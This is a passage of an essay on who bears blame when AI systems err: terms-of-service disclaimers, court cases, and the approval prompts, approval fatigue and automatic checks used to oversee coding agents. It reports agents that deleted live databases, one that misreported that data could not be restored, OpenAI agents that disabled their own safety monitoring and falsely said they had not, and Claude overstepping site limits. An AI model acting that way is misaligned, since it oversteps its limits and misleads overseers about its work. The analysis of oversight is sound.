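Google and Microsoft have used similar language. Google tells users of NotebookLM, its research assistant, to evaluate all output carefully before relying on it, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such clauses. In its 2023 terms for the Bing chatbot, Microsoft described the service as "for entertainment purposes" and told users not to rely on it for advice of any kind, although it had built the chatbot into a search engine.

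OpenAI's clause requires users to judge whether an answer is appropriate and whether it is accurate. Users can usually judge appropriateness, because only they know whether they want an idea for a bedtime story or a dose of medicine for a child. They are often much worse at judging accuracy. OpenAI can test its models on thousands of medical questions and measure how often they are wrong, but a user sees one answer and may have nothing to compare it with.

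OpenAI also forbids customers to use output about a person for decisions that could have a legal or material impact on that person, such as decisions about housing. If the housing clerk pasted applications into an ordinary ChatGPT account and followed its advice, she would be breaking this rule. The rule could protect applicants if OpenAI enforced it, but an applicant would probably never find out what the clerk had done. If he did, OpenAI could reply that she had broken its terms.

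Businesses take on the same duty and can pass it to their own customers. OpenAI's *Business Terms* make a business "solely responsible" for its use of output and for evaluating it. An earlier version of Anthropic's business terms also required companies to warn their users not to rely on factual statements without checking them. The housing office's chatbot might therefore carry its notice because a supplier's contract required it. The supplier has told the housing office to check the output, and the office has told the applicant, who has nobody to pass the job on to.

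Requiring users to check AI output can also help a company with regulation. Under OpenAI's *Service Terms*, clinicians who use ChatGPT for Healthcare should always verify its answers and exercise their own judgment, without "relying primarily or solely on the output". They must not use it to analyse medical images. Both instructions closely resemble conditions in the 21st Century Cures Act, which exempts some software for doctors from medical device rules. The terms may therefore help OpenAI argue that the product doesn't need approval as a device, and may also reduce its liability if a doctor follows bad advice. Checking the output is also good medical practice, so the requirement can be sincere even though it benefits OpenAI.

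In *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, Clyde (2021) criticised the burden that human review puts on paid workers such as content moderators. Consumer terms give a similar job to users, who are not paid for it and may be paying for the product.

### Caps, indemnities and arbitration

Suppose a customer pays $20 a month for a chatbot and loses $30,000 by following its bad tax advice. If the terms are enforceable, he can recover at most $240 from OpenAI or $120 from Anthropic. Someone with a free account could recover at most $100 from either. Both companies also exclude liability for indirect losses, such as lost profits.

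Anthropic states that it would not offer its services without these limits, and there is a reasonable argument for some limit. A company that charges $20 a month can't insure every decision that millions of people make with its product, and unlimited liability would probably raise prices or lead the company to refuse useful questions about health, law and money. But under a cap this low, the developer pays about the same for a serious error as for a trivial one, so the contract gives it little financial reason to prevent serious errors.

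The caps bind only people who accepted the contract, and only as far as the law allows. Many legal systems do not let a company exclude liability for causing death or for gross negligence, and EU law limits such clauses further. Both companies acknowledge in their terms that some exclusions may not apply to every user. Even so, a customer who reads that he can recover at most $100 may give up a claim that a court would have allowed.

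An *indemnity* is a promise to cover someone else's losses. If a user posts a false statement that Claude wrote about a neighbour, and the neighbour sues Anthropic, Anthropic's terms make the user responsible for the company's damages and legal fees as far as the law permits. OpenAI requires an indemnity only from businesses and organisations.

Some indemnities protect customers instead of developers. Since 2023, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to defend certain business customers against copyright claims over their systems' output, usually with conditions. Microsoft, for example, required customers to keep its content filters on. Developers are therefore willing to accept some liability for output when it helps them win large customers. These promises concern intellectual property, so they would not help a business that lost money because of a wrong answer.

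OpenAI's terms also send most disputes to private arbitration and rule out class actions and jury trials. Users can opt out of arbitration within 30 days of opening an account, and can still bring individual claims in small claims court. Hardly anyone would hire a lawyer to recover $240, and class actions exist partly to make such claims worth bringing by combining thousands of them. Without class actions, a developer could make the same mistake with many customers and never have to explain it to a judge.

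### The warning on the screen and the advertising

Far more people see the short notice near ChatGPT's text box, which says that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that users should check important information. The notice is true and easy to understand, but it looks the same whether an answer is right or wrong, so it can't help users decide which answers to check.

Users may not be able to tell from an answer whether it is accurate. Anthropic warns that outputs may contain inaccuracies even if they appear accurate "because of their level of detail or specificity". A user who heeds this warning must check every important answer. Checking 50 such answers a week at six minutes each would take her five hours, possibly more than the chatbot saved her. The transcripts that Biswas and Lin studied suggest that most users will check a few answers and trust the rest, though the warning also covers the answers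 they don't check.

Advertising pushes users to trust AI more. On 14 October 2026 eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, mainly over safety claims that they call unfounded, particularly those made to parents. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the attorneys general also argue that the company falsely presented its product as "trustworthy and reliable". The harms they list include dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice. Florida had brought a similar case in June. The states are suing to enforce their own laws and never accepted OpenAI's terms, so OpenAI can't use its arbitration clause to keep them out of court.

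The terms could help either side in these cases. OpenAI can cite them as proof that it told customers about the risk of errors. The states can reply that a company should not call its product reliable elsewhere if its contract tells people not to rely on it. An encyclopaedia can be reliable and still contain mistakes, so the two messages are not strictly contradictory, but a customer who has seen only the advertising will reasonably expect to do less checking than the contract requires.

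Anthropic's contract contains a mild version of the same contrast. In the first clause, the company describes itself as working to build "reliable" AI systems, and in the eleventh it disclaims any warranty of reliability. This isn't dishonest, because the first clause states an aim rather than a promise, but more people will read that clause than the disclaimer.

### Warnings that helped a developer

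In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation case brought by Mark Walters, a radio host. Frederick Riehl, a journalist who covers gun rights, had asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. ChatGPT falsely told him that the lawsuit accused Walters of embezzling from the foundation. Walters had nothing to do with the lawsuit.

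The judge held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. OpenAI's terms and on-screen notices warned of errors, and ChatGPT had told Riehl during the conversation that it could not open the document he had linked to. Riehl also had a copy of the complaint. He found within about an hour and a half that the accusation was false, and he never published it.

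The warnings were only one of several reasons for the ruling. The judge also found that Walters had no recoverable damages and had not shown that OpenAI was at fault. OpenAI might have had a harder time defending itself if Riehl had believed the accusation and published it. The decision comes from a trial court, so other courts need not follow it.

The case also shows how a warning can defeat the claim of someone who never saw it. A false statement harms its subject only if other people believe it, so a warning that makes readers doubt the statement could reduce the harm to Walters. Tesla's warnings to its driver could not protect the bystanders in *Benavides* in the same way. But if readers ignore the warning, Walters's reputation suffers anyway, and the developer can still argue that the readers should have known better.

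### Air Canada's chatbot

After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could book at the normal price and apply for the discount within 90 days. The airline then refused the discount because its actual policy did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt took the airline to the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia.

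Air Canada argued that it was not responsible for what its chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions, and called the argument remarkable. In February 2024 it found the airline negligent and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

The airline also pointed out that the chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct policy. Like Riehl, Moffatt therefore had the means to check the answer, and doing so would have taken him a minute. The tribunal rejected this argument because Air Canada had not explained why customers should have to check one part of its website against another.

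The two cases differ mainly in what the chatbot was asked about. OpenAI had no special knowledge of the lawsuit Riehl asked about, whereas Air Canada wrote the fare policy, chose to let a chatbot explain it, and was the obvious place for a customer to ask. A company whose chatbot answers questions about the company's own rules has a weak case for saying that the customer should have looked elsewhere.

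The ruling doesn't settle whether Air Canada could have avoided liability by putting a warning next to the chatbot. If a warning were enough, a company could replace its telephone staff with a chatbot, save their wages, and leave customers to pay for the chatbot's mistakes. A court might reasonably question the purpose of a chatbot that customers could not rely on even for the price of a ticket.

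### Misuse as a defence

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after discussing it with ChatGPT for months. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that the chatbot had encouraged him and discouraged him from confiding in them. OpenAI replied that his death resulted from his "misuse" and "unauthorized use" of the product (Lawler, 2025, *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites ‘misuse’ of ChatGPT*). It cited rules against teenagers using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and against anyone bypassing its protective measures. It also cited a rule against using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm, quoted in PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's 'misuse' of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide*.

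The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, objected that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine's ChatGPT Rule Violations as Potential Cause* reports. A rule against self-harm gives a company grounds to interrupt a conversation or close an account, but it seems unlikely to protect someone in a crisis who has never read it. Adam's parents also allege that OpenAI's own monitoring system repeatedly flagged his messages and that the company did nothing. If this is true, OpenAI knew more about the danger than his parents did and had more power to interrupt the conversations.

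OpenAI also makes arguments that don't depend on its terms. It says that Adam had been suicidal for years before he used ChatGPT, he looked for information elsewhere, and the chatbot directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. These arguments concern whether ChatGPT caused his death and whether its safeguards were reasonable. A jury could accept some of them and still think it wrong to blame a teenager for breaking a contract.

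In February 2026, a San Francisco judge granted a petition to coordinate 12 lawsuits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) lists the Raines' case among the 12. Bernard and Hendrix report that four more people's claims followed in October, and that the advocacy group behind them expects those claims to join the same proceeding. On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco* reported that the families did not yet know whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible.

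### Workday and the employers

Unlike a chatbot user, who knows which product gave the answer, a job applicant may know only that an employer rejected him. He may also have to choose whether to hold the employer or its software vendor responsible. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs with employers that screened applicants through Workday's software. All of them rejected him, often within minutes, according to Chang's *Algorithm as Agent* (2026). In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers.

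Workday says that it supplies software and that employers make the hiring decisions. The federal laws Mobley relied on apply to employers and their "agents". He argued that Workday was the employers' agent because they had handed it part of their hiring.

In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed this argument to proceed. She dismissed the claim that Workday had discriminated intentionally, but kept the claims of *disparate impact*, in which a practice disadvantages a protected group, even unintentionally. Mobley described the software as doing more than mechanically applying employers' criteria and as "participating in the decisionmaking process". Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024) reports that Lin worried employers could otherwise delegate hiring, promotion and pay to outside tools and leave applicants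 with little recourse. Smith Gambrell Russell's *AI Hiring Tools Under Fire* notes that the court also stressed Mobley's allegation that no human meaningfully oversaw the rejections.

In ordinary agency law, an agent acts under the control of the party that appoints it. Developers like Workday can therefore argue that they are independent contractors, not agents, because employers can't inspect or direct a secret scoring method. Chang replies that the employer only needs the *right* to control the developer, even if it never uses that right. Employers can cancel the contract, switch off features, audit the results and overrule individual rejections.

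In Chang's reply, an unused power to overrule the software would help make the developer liable as the employer's agent, rather than direct blame away from the software. Chang would still exempt companies that only provide a tool, such as a database that does not score anyone. Developers might therefore remove scores and rankings from their products, or merely rename them.

In May 2025 Lin let the age discrimination claim proceed as a nationwide collective action, which other applicants can join. Workday had processed about 1.1 billion applications in the period covered. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that on 22 June 2026 Lin rejected the argument that Workday's liability under California law must depend on that of its customers. A company that carries out regulated hiring activities for an employer can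 be directly liable for its own part in them. None of these rulings decides whether the software discriminated.

The evidence needed to decide that has been hard to get. In May 2026 another judge in the case refused to make Workday produce its customers' data on applicants, because Workday had no legal right to demand the data from them. Some customers had told the plaintiffs to get the data from Workday. The judge encouraged everyone to cooperate. OQ had a similar problem with SCHUFA and her bank.

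The same judge ruled that Workday could keep its bias-testing data secret, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the tests to give legal advice. Workday had told the public in an "AI Fact Sheet" that it tests for bias, but Maatman and colleagues report that mentioning the tests did not oblige it to reveal them. Without confidentiality, companies might test less, because every bad result could become evidence against them. But confidentiality also means that applicants and employers have to take the fact sheet on trust. Workday did have to hand over reports on the make-up of its own workforce, because it hires with the same tools.

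### Who pays for invented citations

Professionals have had little success blaming chatbots. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel of the federal court in Manhattan fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim against an airline. One of the lawyers, Steven Schwartz, had used ChatGPT for research, and it produced several court decisions that did not exist. When he asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, the reply was yes. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing without reading any of the cases. Both men stood by the cases after the airline's lawyers said they could not find them, and Castel made clear that an early admission would have counted in their favour.

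Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, maintains a public database of court decisions about AI-invented content in court filings, and it had more than 500 entries by November 2025. When judges impose penalties in these cases, they penalize the people who filed the documents, not the AI developer.

This is usually fair to lawyers. A lawyer who signs a filing vouches for it to the court, and had to check citations long before chatbots existed. OpenAI can't take over that duty, because it has no part in the case and doesn't know what the lawyer will file. A lawyer with access to a legal database can also find out in a few minutes whether a decision exists, with or without a warning from ChatGPT. The argument is weaker for people who represent themselves, who also appear often in Charlotin's database. They may not know that a chatbot can invent a convincing case, and they may not have access to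 the databases that lawyers use.

In May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* published a summer reading list in which 10 of the 15 books did not exist. Marco Buscaglia, a freelance writer, had used AI to compile it for King Features, a company that sells ready-made material to newspapers. He said the mistake was entirely his, and King Features stopped working with him. The newspaper said it would not charge subscribers for the edition.

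Buscaglia could have looked up every title in less than an hour, so he deserved much of the blame. But King Features sold the list and the *Sun-Times* printed it, apparently without checking that the books existed. Readers had trusted the newspaper's name, and most had never heard of Buscaglia. He lost a client, while the two organisations suffered mainly embarrassment. All three had a duty to their own customers, and relying on a chatbot or a freelancer did not remove it.

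Medical advice is much harder to check than a book title. The parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had designed a schedule for reducing the medication that was keeping her alive (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). A Florida pastor who also sued alleges that ChatGPT's inaccurate advice led him to delay care until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs (Law360, *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). Under OpenAI's terms, neither user was supposed to treat output as a substitute for professional advice. If the pastor's account is correct, he was using ChatGPT to decide whether he needed a doctor, and he could only have checked its answer reliably by seeing one.

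## Approval prompts and blame for AI agents

A person who asks a chatbot for advice still decides whether to follow it, but an *AI agent* acts by itself. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the roughly one million agent actions Anthropic sampled, and most of the evidence about supervising agents comes from programmers.

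Many agents ask the user for permission before acting. This *approval prompt* gives the user the job of checking each step and creates a record that the user agreed.

### What the user can know

Suppose an IT worker at the housing office asks a coding agent to remove duplicate applications from the database. The agent writes a command that deletes records, then pauses for her approval. A box on her screen shows the command above a short description, "Remove duplicate applications". She can approve it, refuse it, or approve it and tell the agent not to ask again. She approves it. The command treats any two applications from the same address as duplicates, so it deletes the applications of sixty people who live in shared houses.

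When the agent proposes the command, she knows what she asked for, but not how the agent decided what counts as a "duplicate". She could read its working notes, but they can be many pages long and may not reflect what led to the command. The description is true but limited, and because the agent wrote it, it contains the same misunderstanding as the command. To spot the mistake, she would have to read the code, know how the office stores addresses and remember that housemates apply separately. She would also need to know whether the agent is working on the live database or a copy.

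Her choice is also narrow. A bare yes or no gives her little more than what Chiodo and colleagues call trivial monitoring, the power to let a system proceed or stop it. If she refuses without explaining why, the agent may soon propose something similar. If she approves, the log records that she authorised the deletion, but not whether she understood it.

A better prompt, such as "Delete 60 applications from 24 addresses", would probably have made her stop to ask why there were so many.

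### A burden without the means to carry it

Mitchell and colleagues argue that users carry almost all of the burden of overseeing agents but have virtually none of the tools they would need to do it well. Besides finishing her own work, a user must judge whether each step is accurate and safe, keep track of a long plan and foresee what might go wrong. The agent produces text faster than she can read it. After enough approval prompts, she stops paying close attention to what she approves, which is known as *approval fatigue*.

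The most direct evidence Mitchell and colleagues cite comes from programmers. In a 2026 study by Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, experienced developers took shortcuts when supervising coding agents. They treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Mitchell and colleagues also cite a workshop paper by Catalan and colleagues, whose title begins "I'm not reading all of that", as early evidence that developers mostly respond to these agents quickly and automatically. Passi co-wrote both the Dhanorkar study and the argument it supports, so the two are not independent. The shortcuts are also partly sensible, since programmers write tests so that nobody has to check every line by hand.

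Mitchell and colleagues also argue that heavy use of agents erodes the skills that overseers need ("oversight degrades the overseer"). This is mostly an inference, because they ran no experiment of their own and much of their evidence on skill loss comes from other uses of AI, such as essay writing and colonoscopy, where results from Poland and Norway conflict. None of it measures whether people who have supervised agents for a year catch fewer errors than when they started.

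The last step in Mitchell and colleagues' argument is more speculative, and they call it a "potential" feedback loop. Developers commonly train AI systems on human feedback and judge agents partly by how often users disapprove. If tired users approve plans that merely read well, and a developer counts those approvals as successes, training could favour agents that write confident summaries and oversimplified plans, even if nobody intended it. This would require developers to train on approvals without checking them against another measure of quality, and the paper does not show that any developer has done this.

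### How often users approve

The largest published figures on approval come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approved 97% of its prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off, and 62% of users had at some point either switched them off or told the agent to stop asking about a type of command. Anthropic published the figures to explain why it was replacing most of the prompts with an automatic check, so it had a reason to emphasise how badly prompts work.

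Most of the commands were probably harmless, so the 97% approval rate does not show that users were careless. The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented before starting work. They may have read the plans more closely than the commands, or they may have rejected safe plans because they wanted the work done another way.

An experiment gives better evidence, because the researchers knew which command was dangerous. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for what it described as a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor changed the text of one prompt to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts.

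The decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but it may also have occurred because people who click quickly are more likely to reach a fiftieth prompt. The testers were also working in a test environment, and programmers might be more careful when their own files are at risk. But even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still approve most of them.

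These figures make one part of the feedback loop more plausible, because they suggest an approval carries very little information. Suppose one command in 100 is dangerous, and users approve 97% of the safe commands and 86% of the dangerous ones. An approved command then has about a 0.9% chance of being dangerous, compared with 1% before review. A developer who trained an agent on such approvals would learn almost nothing about which commands were safe.

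Critics might reply that people will learn to supervise agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, often as one step in a longer plan. Anthropic's autonomy study gives the critics some support. New users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with 750 sessions of experience. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns (each lasting from when it starts working until it stops), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving every action to watching and stepping in.

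Some of them probably have, but people interrupt an agent for many reasons. Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 interruptions, and the most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% when the user already had enough help to carry on alone. An agent that runs without prompts may also work for longer in each turn, leaving more time to interrupt it. The interruption rate shows that experienced users remain involved, but not that they catch dangerous actions.

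### Amazon's "user error"

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, let the company's Kiro coding agent change a system that customers were using. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, which summarises a *Financial Times* report based on four people familiar with the matter. The 13-hour interruption that followed affected Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their AWS spending, in one region in mainland China.

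Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". A spokesperson told The Stack that an engineer was using a role with "broader permissions than expected", and that Kiro requests authorisation by default before it acts. Amazon also said that any developer tool, or a person working manually, could have caused the same problem, and that no customers had contacted it about the interruption.

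Amazon has a point about permissions. If one engineer's account can delete a live system, the company is at risk whether the engineer uses an AI agent or types the command himself. But Amazon does not explain in its reply why Kiro deleted the environment, which a prospective customer would want to know. It is also unclear whether Kiro prompted the engineer for approval first, and even if it did, we could not learn much from the engineer's approval.

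The word "user" also covers several people, including whoever ran Kiro, whoever set the permissions, and whoever decided how many people had to approve a change. The *Financial Times* reported that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the person using them, and that the engineers did not need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. This sensible remedy corrects a gap in the company's procedures that an individual engineer could not have closed.

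In this case the explanation did not move costs onto a customer, because Amazon built the agent, used it and employed the engineer. It mainly protected Kiro's reputation, and GeekWire points out that Amazon also sells such tools to AWS customers. If one of those customers had suffered the same outage, the same explanation would have put the blame on the customer.

Amazon and the *Financial Times* also disagree about a second incident, which the newspaper attributed to another Amazon AI tool. Amazon called the claim that the incident affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that it happened elsewhere in Amazon. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent work without intervening, and that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable".

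Fortune (2026), citing CNBC and the *Financial Times*, reports that in March 2026 internal Amazon documents on a "trend of incidents" originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting to discuss them. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI had not caused it. This time the company accepted more responsibility, saying that its systems had allowed a team's user error "to have broader impact than it should have". The deletion looks bad, but it does not establish that AI caused the incidents, because the early draft may have been wrong.

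### Replit's apology

Replit, which sells a coding agent to the public, responded very differently in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, the founder of a community for software businesses, was trying out the agent when it deleted his live database. He had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change anything, and told the agent to show him all proposed changes before making them, according to SFist (2025). The agent then told him that he could not restore the data, but he restored it himself, as Fortune (2025) reports.

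Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it "should never be possible". He promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation, according to NDTV. Replit also began separating customers' development databases from their live ones and worked on a mode in which the agent can only plan. Separate databases protect live data even if the agent ignores an instruction in the chat or the customer approves something carelessly.

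Replit would have found it hard to blame Lemkin, who had given a clear instruction and was posting screenshots of the results to a large audience. Amazon was dealing with its own employee, and it said Kiro had not exceeded its permissions. The two cases therefore don't prove that Replit is the more responsible company, but they do show that a company can treat its agent's deletion of data as a product fault, even when a customer has chosen to use the agent on live data.

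Reports of the incident also quoted the agent's messages, in which it described a "catastrophic failure of judgment" and said it had "panicked". The messages are poor evidence of why it deleted the data, since it had just been wrong about whether the data could be restored, but readers could easily take them for a confession. An agent can't pay a refund or redesign a product, so its apology can't replace one from the company.

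### Incidents at the developers themselves

OpenAI and Anthropic both published reports in October 2026 about agents they were running themselves. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI described two cases in which agents weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks. The agents had taken routine instructions as permission. OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence, but that it did not yet have a "satisfying explanation".

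OpenAI described the behaviour as a problem with its models and began developing tests for it. It could have said instead that its staff gave unclear instructions, much as Amazon said that its engineer had the wrong permissions. In one of the cases, the agent also falsely told the user that it had left the monitoring in place. Even at OpenAI, which has far more expertise than most customers, a user who relied on the agent's summary would have believed that nothing was wrong.

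Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude took actions it should not have taken on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic called the impact minimal, briefed the White House and notified the agencies involved. It also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

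Neither company had a customer to blame for these incidents, so the reports do not show how the companies would respond if a customer's agent did the same thing. Their contracts leave the checking to users, which suggests they would respond less generously. But the reports make it harder to assume that a customer must have caused such a failure, because agents that misread instructions from a developer's own staff will sometimes misread instructions from customers too.

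### Replacing the prompt with an automatic check

There is a good case for approval prompts because, before any damage is done, they reach the person who knows what the task is for. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls asking about every command and file change a "safe default", but notes that it prevents users from starting a large task and walking away. Many engineers dislike the prompts. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, engineers at one company "hated babysitting approval prompts", but the company considered letting them switch the prompts off too dangerous for security and legal reasons.

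Anthropic's answer to this is auto mode, in which a separate automated check examines each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans on 14 August 2026, and in October Anthropic announced that most of its Claude apps would make the same change. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* explains that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can also pass some approvals to a separate reviewer agent.

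In the experiment with 1,053 testers, Anthropic ran the same dangerous commands through auto mode, which blocked 89% of them. Readers can calculate from the published figures how often the testers and auto mode made the same mistake.

| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 |

If the office used auto mode and kept a human who performed like these testers, the human would catch only six more dangerous commands, raising the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. About one in ten dangerous commands, 110 in all, would still get past both.

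The experiment favours auto mode because every test command was dangerous. It could not show how often the check blocks harmless commands, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. But users had chosen their own settings, and those doing riskier work may have preferred to approve each step themselves.

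An automatic check can also catch a mistake like the one Amazon blamed for the Kiro outage. In one case at Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control. Anthropic says auto mode blocked this because the role went far beyond the request. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend automated checks, along with limits on what an agent may do unasked and prompts that group related actions for review. But they want the checks to save the user's attention for decisions that need it, and they argue that better tools alone won't prevent fatigue or a loss of skill.

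In auto mode, an automatic check replaces the prompt, so the user no longer approves each action. If the housing office's agent deletes the sixty applications in this mode, the log contains no record of the IT worker approving the deletion. The developer built both the agent and the check that let the command through, and made that check the default. The developer should therefore bear more responsibility than if the IT worker had approved the command, unless she told the agent to delete those records.

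If auto mode blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. The user then takes over at a difficult moment, possibly after an hour of paying no attention, much like a driver when a self-driving car hands back control. Anthropic also recommends that people review Claude's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems. This is prudent because auto mode's check misses some dangerous commands, but Anthropic's own experiment suggests that a user who clicks through prompts will miss most of them too. The advice would be more useful if it told people to review the plan or have a colleague approve the change.

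Anthropic's figures also weaken any defence that relies on a user's approval. A developer that knows 86% of testers approved a clearly dangerous command cannot reasonably treat a click as proof that the user understood the risk. This applies to Anthropic and, now that the figures are public, to other developers with similar prompts.

Companies can still blame the user for a setting instead of a click. A developer could say that the IT worker chose auto mode, or that she failed to turn the prompts back on before giving the agent access to a live database. Amazon already explains the Kiro outage this way, attributing it to an error in the permissions, which someone had set before Kiro deleted anything. Blaming a user for a setting is fair if she understood what it allowed and had the authority to change it, but much less fair if the developer chose it for her and she never opened the menu.

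## How to tell effective oversight from performative oversight

A click on "approve" proves little about whether human oversight works, so outsiders need other evidence. The evidence they need depends on what the human is there to do, which organisations and lawmakers often don't specify.

### What the human is for

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine roles a person may play in an automated decision. The table applies them to the housing clerk, who has 72 seconds to confirm or refuse each of the software's recommendations.

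| Role | What the person is there to do | Does the clerk do it? |
|---|---|---|
| **Corrective** | Fix errors, allow for unusual cases and counter bias | Probably seldom, given the pace |
| **Resilience** | Take over or stop the system when it breaks down | Only if she can halt the queue |
| **Justificatory** | Give reasons for decisions | Only if she can see the software's reasons |
| **Dignitary** | Make sure that someone treats the applicant as a person | Hardly, since she never speaks to him |
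| **Accountability** | Answer for the outcome | Yes, the office disciplined her |
| **Stand-in** | Show that the organisation has done something about the risks | Yes, the office advertises her review |
| **Friction** | Slow the system down | Yes, the software alone would be much faster |
| **Warm body** | Keep a job in human hands | Yes |
| **Interface** | Help people use the system | No, the chatbot does this |

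Each role requires different powers. Crootof and colleagues point out that a person who corrects errors must be able to change the result, whereas a person who explains decisions needs only to understand them. Someone who is there only to absorb liability needs no power at all. The clerk can therefore succeed as a stand-in while failing at the role her applicants care about, which is correcting errors.

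A human reviewer can serve a real purpose even if they catch few errors. Crootof and colleagues suggest that people might want a judge to pass sentence even if software predicted reoffending more accurately, because a defendant deserves to have a person decide and explain the punishment. The judge's oversight would be performative only if the court had presented her as a check on the software's mistakes and she did not work as one.

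Dignity and explanation are also easy to fake. Crootof and colleagues cite a study in which people saw a legal decision as less legitimate the more AI contributed to it. An organisation could therefore make its decisions look more legitimate by having a person explain them, even if the explanation had nothing to do with how the software reached them. Professions may be similarly tempted to promise to catch errors when their real aim is to protect jobs, and this can distract lawmakers from other remedies, such as requiring better software.

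Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to state the human's role, or to make organisations state it and penalise those that misstate it. If the housing office had to declare that its clerk corrects errors, applicants could ask how many she corrects. The office might instead declare an easier role, such as explaining decisions, but applicants would then know not to count on her to find mistakes.

### Four conditions for an effective overseer

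Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, assume that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. They argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions:

1. *Causal power*: she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
2. *Epistemic access*: she knows enough about the situation, including which action would reduce the risk.
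3. *Self-control*: she can choose any of the available actions and carry it out, which includes being able to keep her mind on the task.
4. *Fitting intentions*: she wants to reduce the risk, while giving due weight to other people's interests.

The clerk has causal power if refusing to confirm a rejection stops it, but not if the file returns to the queue until someone confirms it. She has epistemic access to the misread income if the payslip is on her screen and she has time to compare the figures. Her self-control is doubtful by the 350th file of the day, however conscientious she is. She may want to help applicants, but her intentions will fit the role less well if the office rewards her for clearing the queue.

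An overseer can have the power to act without the information needed to use it. In August 2017 the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* collided with another vessel, killing ten sailors. Crootof and colleagues describe how the new navigation system had let helmsmen transfer steering control between stations without realising it. A notice on the screen showed which station was steering, but the type was so small that neither of the two helmsmen noticed it, and they did not know which of them was steering the ship. The US Navy found the captain at fault and charged him with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to putting a modified version of the system on its destroyers.

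A lack of power can also make overseers feel that they know less. In the drone experiment by Faas and colleagues, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable about the situation and less connected to the crash than those who had one.

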